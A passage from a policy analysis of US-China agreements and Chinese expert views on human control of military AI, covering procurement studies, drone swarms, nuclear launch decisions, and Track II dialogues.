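No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump spoke only of a need for "joint guardrails" and gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

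Bessent's own phrases also differ in scope. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone's decision to target a single truck, but in the same sentence he limited the ban on autonomy to major military actions. Later he said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This last version would require nothing more of the general with 1,000 loitering munitions once the offensive had begun.

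Xi may have agreed to this privately and preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent, who presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of the trip, may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. The public accounts fit either possibility. Until China confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat it as an American report than as a Chinese promise.

Xi's published sentence is broader than Bessent's version because, taken literally, it applies to all AI, including the military's. It also has authority because Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. But the sentence appears next to a call for cooperation on AI safety risks, with no reference to weapons, so a Chinese officer would have little reason to read it as an instruction about drones.

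### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

The Chinese leadership wants its armed forces to use much more AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in October 2025 the party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. AI is attractive partly because an army that finds targets and chooses a response faster than its opponent has an advantage, but that speed also leaves officers less time to question the software's recommendations.

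Procurement records give some idea of how far this has gone. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They identified 338 organisations that had won at least two of the contracts. State-owned defence groups were among the leading suppliers, but about three quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership.

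Having so many suppliers makes a promise of human control harder to carry out. The army would have to write the requirement into contracts with hundreds of companies, many of them used to civilian customers, and then test whether each product met it. Contract award notices usually list the buyer, the winner and the product in a few words, so readers can rarely tell from them whether a drone needs human permission to strike.

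Requests for bids reveal more about what officers want. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. The military wanted AI for many purposes, including combining data from different sensors, supporting commanders' decisions and operating unmanned vehicles. However, it may never receive working versions of what it requested.

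More recent evidence comes from *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), for which Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. About two dozen tenders and patents were for drones that could recognise and follow targets and operate in formation with little human intervention. Reuters could not confirm that all of the products existed, and companies also patent ideas they never build.

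All three studies rely on what the Chinese military and its suppliers choose to publish, so they miss secret contracts. The most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command, are the most likely to be secret. Suppliers also have an incentive to call ordinary software AI. Even a complete list of purchases would not show how officers set up the software, what their orders allow, or what the weapon does when its communications link fails, and these are most of what matters for human control.

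### Planning software, swarms and missile warning

Decision-support software is relevant to Beijing's promise about major decisions. Reuters describes a system that Xi'an Technological University built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers reported that it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. These figures don't measure the quality of the system's advice.

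If the figures are right, a commander using such a system would still choose the plan and so be involved in the decision, but nobody could check 10,000 scenarios in the time saved. The commander could ask for the main assumptions, have staff test a few scenarios by hand, or reject the advice. An army that buys the software for its speed may not give its officers time for any of this. It would then formally keep the promise on major decisions, but the commander would contribute very little to them.

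The promise of human control over weapons is harder to apply to drone swarms. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. If the soldier can call the drones back, the swarm may be acceptable under China's definition, even though one person cannot follow 200 drones at once.

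A televised test is also a poor guide to how the swarm would behave in a war, because the producers choose what to show and an enemy would try to cut the link between the soldier and the swarm. A drone that lost the link could return, land, continue searching without attacking, or attack on its own. The first three responses are compatible with human control. Two identical-looking drones might respond differently because of a single software setting, which the army could change shortly before a battle.

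The most relevant evidence on nuclear weapons concerns warning time. According to the US Defense Department's December 2025 annual report on China's military, China is working towards being able to launch a counterstrike after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. Its satellites can reportedly warn a command centre within a few minutes of a launch. The United States is a rival with its own interest in the subject, but commercial satellite images of new missile silos support the report's broader picture of a larger and readier force.

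Launching on warning does not require AI, and a human can still give the order. But it gives leaders only minutes to find out what has happened, less time than they had when China relied on absorbing an attack and retaliating later. They will therefore depend more on whatever system sorts the satellite data, so the difference between "decision" and "informing" matters for China in practice.

### Does any known system break a promise?

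No publicly known Chinese weapon has all five traits in China's proposed ban. The swarm in the televised test had a supervisor, and nothing suggests that it killed indiscriminately or expanded its own functions beyond what its makers expected. The decision-support programs are not weapons.

There is also no public evidence that China has broken the nuclear promise. But outsiders would probably not find such evidence if it existed, because the promise has no inspection procedure and a government would hide an automatic launch system unless it wanted the system to deter an attack. The best reason for confidence in the promise is that Chinese leaders have always kept tight personal control over nuclear weapons, and a machine that could start a nuclear war would take some of that control away from them.

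Procurement records cannot show whether the army would keep the promise of human control over major decisions, because that depends on how commanders behave in a real operation. China has not fought a major war since AI became useful for planning one.

China is most likely to breach its promise about weapons when jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. In 2019, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. If such a drone kept attacking after its operator could no longer stop it, that would breach the promise but not China's proposed ban. But advertisements often exaggerate, and Esper was speaking about exports, so his remark does not establish how China's own forces use such drones.

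China can reply that its policy never excluded highly autonomous weapons, as long as humans can suspend them and they comply with international humanitarian law. Building a swarm is therefore not proof of hypocrisy. The United States has comparable programmes. Its army was testing a ground vehicle called Origin in 2020 (pictured in Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), and its Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems.

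The reply is correct but not very reassuring. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that China's narrow ban leaves out many autonomous capabilities that China is developing, and that some of these could still violate IHL in practice. A weapon that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well on a test range might do so badly in a crowded city. If it hit civilians, responsibility would also be harder to assign, because a human had supervised the weapon without choosing the target.

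China is supposed to find such problems before it uses a weapon. It belongs to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 obliges each party to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Mako finds that Beijing reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers are similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building. Publishing a full review could help an enemy find a weapon's weaknesses, but China could disclose with little risk its general rule for what drones must do when they lose contact with their operators. The rule would show whether they must break off an attack, as the promise of control at all times implies, or may continue, in which case "control" would mean only that a human had sent them.

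## What Chinese scientists and security experts say about military AI

The Beijing red lines that Chinese scientists signed do not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command. One signatory, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has spoken publicly about both, and on some points he asks for more than his government does. The Chinese experts who discuss military AI with foreigners are mostly lawyers and scholars of international relations, who meet American and European counterparts in Track II dialogues.

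### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting. Zeng was one of two invited experts, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he gave his personal view, which included four demands:

- Humans must control all AI-enabled weapon systems, and that control has to be "adequate, effective and responsible".
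- AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions.
- States must prevent AI-enabled weapons from spreading, because someone would very likely misuse them.
- Humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and be responsible for it.

His main reason was that today's AI processes information without understanding it, and so cannot be a responsible agent. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, since even a program that always picked the right target would not know what death is. But an artillery shell understands nothing either, and the officer who fires it can still be responsible for where it lands. The argument is therefore a stronger case for holding a human responsible for each strike than for requiring a human to approve it.

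Zeng's standard for control is stricter than the official one in two ways. It applies to all AI-enabled weapons, while Chinese diplomats usually promise control over "relevant" ones. He also wanted to avoid "cognitive overload", when people have to follow more than they can take in. The televised swarm of 200 drones under one soldier would probably not meet his standard, even if the soldier could recall them all.

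The state-run Global Times published his text the next day, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), so the authorities were evidently comfortable with it.

Zeng directs that centre, whose website carried a bolder document in November 2022. The Defense AI and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2022) would limit military AI to national defence and to what is necessary, and would forbid the use of LAWS. A few months earlier, China's government had proposed banning only weapons with all five of the traits it listed. The network's ban would be far broader than that if it covered any weapon that kills without human intervention, but almost the same if it relied on China's 2018 definition of LAWS. The principles were a draft for comments, so they don't show how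 many Chinese experts agreed with them. The network, whose online service Zeng's centre maintains, also accepted that military AI was "to some extent unavoidable", according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Announcing Defense AI and Arms Control Network* (2022).

Whether Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang or the company heads who signed in Beijing made any comparable remarks in 2025 or 2026 is unconfirmed.

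### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

AI researchers outside China raised the issue of autonomous weapons years before IDAIS existed. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its signatories argued that such weapons need no rare materials and would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. They also compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The comparison links autonomous weapons with weapons of mass destruction, which the Chinese scientists later treated as separate subjects.

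Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among the 20,171 signatories of the open letter on autonomous weapons, and the total has since passed 34,000. The number of signatories from China is unconfirmed. *Researchers in China pressured not to sign letter on 'killer robots'* (2015), which Pacific Sentinel reposted from the Taiwanese site Want China Times, suggests why it might be low. But the claim rests on the headline, because the opening paragraphs do not identify any of the researchers or describe the pressure.

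In 2017, founders of AI and robotics companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which urged the convention's parties to find a way to protect people from autonomous weapons but did not specify a ban. Two of the founders, James Chow of UBTECH Robotics and Robert Li of Sankobot, came from China, and neither signed an IDAIS statement. The absence of the later Beijing signatories proves little, since most of them were academics rather than founders, and the companies Zhipu and RealAI did not yet exist.

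The foreign scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed both the 2017 letter and the 2024 Beijing red lines.

### Tsinghua's talks with Brookings

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has discussed AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the participants as influential experts with close government ties. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, has led the American side.

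Several participants in the dialogue explained their methods in Brookings' 2025 public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought this removed one reason for a government to rush and cut corners, namely the belief that its rival is ignoring the dangers.

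Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the war games, wrote scenarios about accidents in which nobody could tell whether China or the United States was at fault. When the participants met in person, she could put Chinese and Americans on the same team. One of the first scenarios involved AI and nuclear weapons. China Daily reported that Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said experts on both sides agreed on the need to "keep AI under the control of human beings".

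The two teams found it harder to agree on what control means. They published a joint glossary in August 2024, but Dong Ting of CISS said they were trying to understand why they defined terms like "meaningful human control" differently, as well as to agree on definitions.

Some participants have since made more specific proposals. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson suggests ways to rank the causes of a military crisis involving AI, and members of both delegations respond. Kahl proposes that a human must authorise any use of weapons when Chinese and American forces meet in peacetime, for example when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft. He also proposes that each side give notice of drone swarm exercises and promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command.

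Sun Chenghao of CISS responds that nuclear command and identifying targets for lethal attack need a human who either approves each action or supervises and can step in. He says surveillance and logistics could gradually run without such a person. He adds that in many systems the human role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", a more candid admission than any in China's official papers. He also wants the major technological powers to agree on "red lines", military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, but he doesn't list them.

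In the 2026 collection, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He would instead break nuclear systems into steps and look for the risks at each one. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that AI enters nuclear decisions at many points, so keeping a human in control of the final launch decision is not enough. That criticism applies directly to Xi's promise in Lima.

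### Tsinghua's talks with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a mediation organisation based in Geneva, proposed a dialogue on military AI to CISS in October 2023 (CISS, 2023). Chinese and European experts then held four rounds in 2024 and 2025, focusing on decision-support software and how its mistakes could start or widen a conflict.

In one scenario, such a program misidentified a civilian ship. For example, it might label a fishing boat as a warship when the commander has two minutes to respond. The program's training data may have included few boats of that kind. The commander may trust the label because the program is usually right, and the other country has no agreed channel for correcting the mistake. A second scenario dealt with AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict and who is accountable for their unintended effects.

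CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) contains the experts' main proposals:

- Armed forces should slow AI-assisted decisions down at critical stages, so that humans have time to judge and intervene, and humans should keep the final say.
- States should build confidence in phases, beginning with technical faults such as bias and unreliability.
- They should exchange information on incidents and serious vulnerabilities quickly enough to respond to them.
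- Officials from defence and foreign ministries should attend future rounds as observers.

The first proposal addresses a weakness in the promise that humans will be involved in major decisions. It is also the hardest to carry out, because neither side would want to be the only one to slow down, and the experts proposed no way to check that both had. Their summary does not call for a ban on any weapon.

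The third round took place in Seoul on 8 September 2024, the day before the REAIM summit opened there. According to CISS (2024), the experts discussed "responsible military AI" and favoured keeping a human in the loop, clear accountability and stricter standards for identifying targets. Two days later, China's government declined to support the REAIM Blueprint, which had similar aims. The Chinese experts evidently did not share any objection the government had to those aims.

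### Who belongs to both groups

Chinese participants in the HD talks included Qi and Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law, as well as two former staff members of the People's Liberation Army's National Defense University. CISS (2024) reports that the university itself took part in the second round. None of these people is on the IDAIS lists of signatories, but three prominent signatories have a record on military AI.

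| IDAIS signatory | Connection with military AI |
|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Briefed the Security Council; directs the centre that published the 2022 draft principles |
| Fu Ying | Headed CISS when Brookings proposed the dialogue to her in 2019 |
| Xue Lan | Gave a keynote at the fourth HD round, in Munich in February 2025 |

Xue gave his keynote in the session on AI safety, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Other speakers covered modern conflicts and building trust in separate sessions, so his presence is weak evidence that he works on weapons. The institutions overlap more than the people do. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is also vice dean of the Tsinghua institute for AI governance that Xue directs. The Berggruen Institute, which helped host the IDAIS meeting in Venice, has also funded the Brookings talks, according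 to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

The security experts have also begun to discuss the scientists' subject. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman says the Chinese are among those worried that non-state actors could use AI for bioterrorism. Xiao writes in the 2026 collection that small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. The scientists have not discussed the security experts' subject to the same extent, at least in their joint statements.

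### Why the scientists left weapons out

Expertise is a weak explanation for the difference between the two groups, though it is the simplest one and their training does differ. The computer scientists in Beijing signed a rule about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which are further from their field than the software in a drone. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who have much the same expertise as their Chinese colleagues, signed a letter on autonomous weapons, and Zeng briefed the Security Council.

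There is better evidence that experts choose topics on which rivals can agree. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, suggest that China and the United States may reach consensus more easily on social governance than in the "sensitive domain of military security". Sun similarly recommends that the two governments explore cooperation in less sensitive areas and not rush into substantive military talks. But Xiao, Zhu and Sun are security experts advising on relations between governments, so it is an inference that the IDAIS scientists reasoned the same way.

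The foreign signatories make that inference more plausible. Three of them had publicly warned about autonomous weapons in 2017, yet they accepted a list of red lines in 2024 that omitted those weapons. They may have thought that a shorter list would attract more signatures in Beijing, or that American officials would ignore a list that touched on American weapons. The list may also omit drones because IDAIS concentrates on extreme risks from advanced AI, and a single armed drone isn't one. That wouldn't explain why it omits nuclear command, where a mistake could kill more people than almost anything on the list.

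Political risk probably matters too, but the direct evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the 2015 headline. A Chinese scientist who opposes AI help with biological weapons agrees with a treaty his government has joined, whereas one who wants to ban autonomous weapons may be criticising systems the army is trying to buy. Zeng's briefing shows that a Chinese scientist can speak about military AI, though he criticised no Chinese weapon and his main theme, human control, was already official policy. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find an active Chinese debate on the ethics of military AI, with human control led by the Communist Party as one defining principle. Scientists can therefore discuss the subject, but that principle leaves them little room to set limits on the army from outside.

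Only inference supports the idea that university ties to defence research keep the scientists quiet. Some Chinese universities work on military AI, such as Xi'an Technological University with its battle-planning system, but none of the Beijing signatories is listed as working there. Nothing on record connects a signatory's silence to a military contract. Such ties could also make scientists more likely to speak out, because people who build military software know how it fails.

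A deliberate choice of topics is the best supported of these explanations, and political cost may be one reason for the choice.

### Did any expert proposal become policy?

Human control over nuclear launch is the best candidate for an idea that Chinese officials took from the experts, though no published document shows that they did. Kahl said participants in the Brookings dialogue had agreed on the principle and were proud when Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the talks, credited the joint glossary for the progress. Both men have an interest in the dialogue's success. The principle also had many other supporters by then. The United States had included it in the first draft of its own declaration in February 2023, and Guterres and Zeng had both urged it at the Security Council that July.

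The revival of official talks on AI is a similar case. In Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the talks to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in May. Xiao and colleagues and many others also wanted this, and the order of events does not prove that any of them brought the talks back.

Other proposals have had no visible result. Zeng suggested that the Security Council set up a working group on AI, but the UN's June 2026 exchanges on military AI came from a Dutch and South Korean resolution in the General Assembly. The published results of the September 2026 summit include neither Kahl's rule for peacetime encounters nor a list of forbidden military uses like the one Sun wants.

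The state's influence on the experts is easier to document. CISS does research commissioned by the foreign ministry, among others. CISS reports that Xiao drew on policy documents and official positions when she explained in Geneva how China understands military AI terms. Sun's proposals on nuclear weapons start from what Xi had already agreed with Biden.

There is no known documented case of an official Chinese text on military AI adopting a proposal from Zeng or from either dialogue, though one could still exist. Edelman counts governments' "total deniability" as an advantage of Track II talks, and a ministry that borrowed an idea from them would have little reason to admit it.
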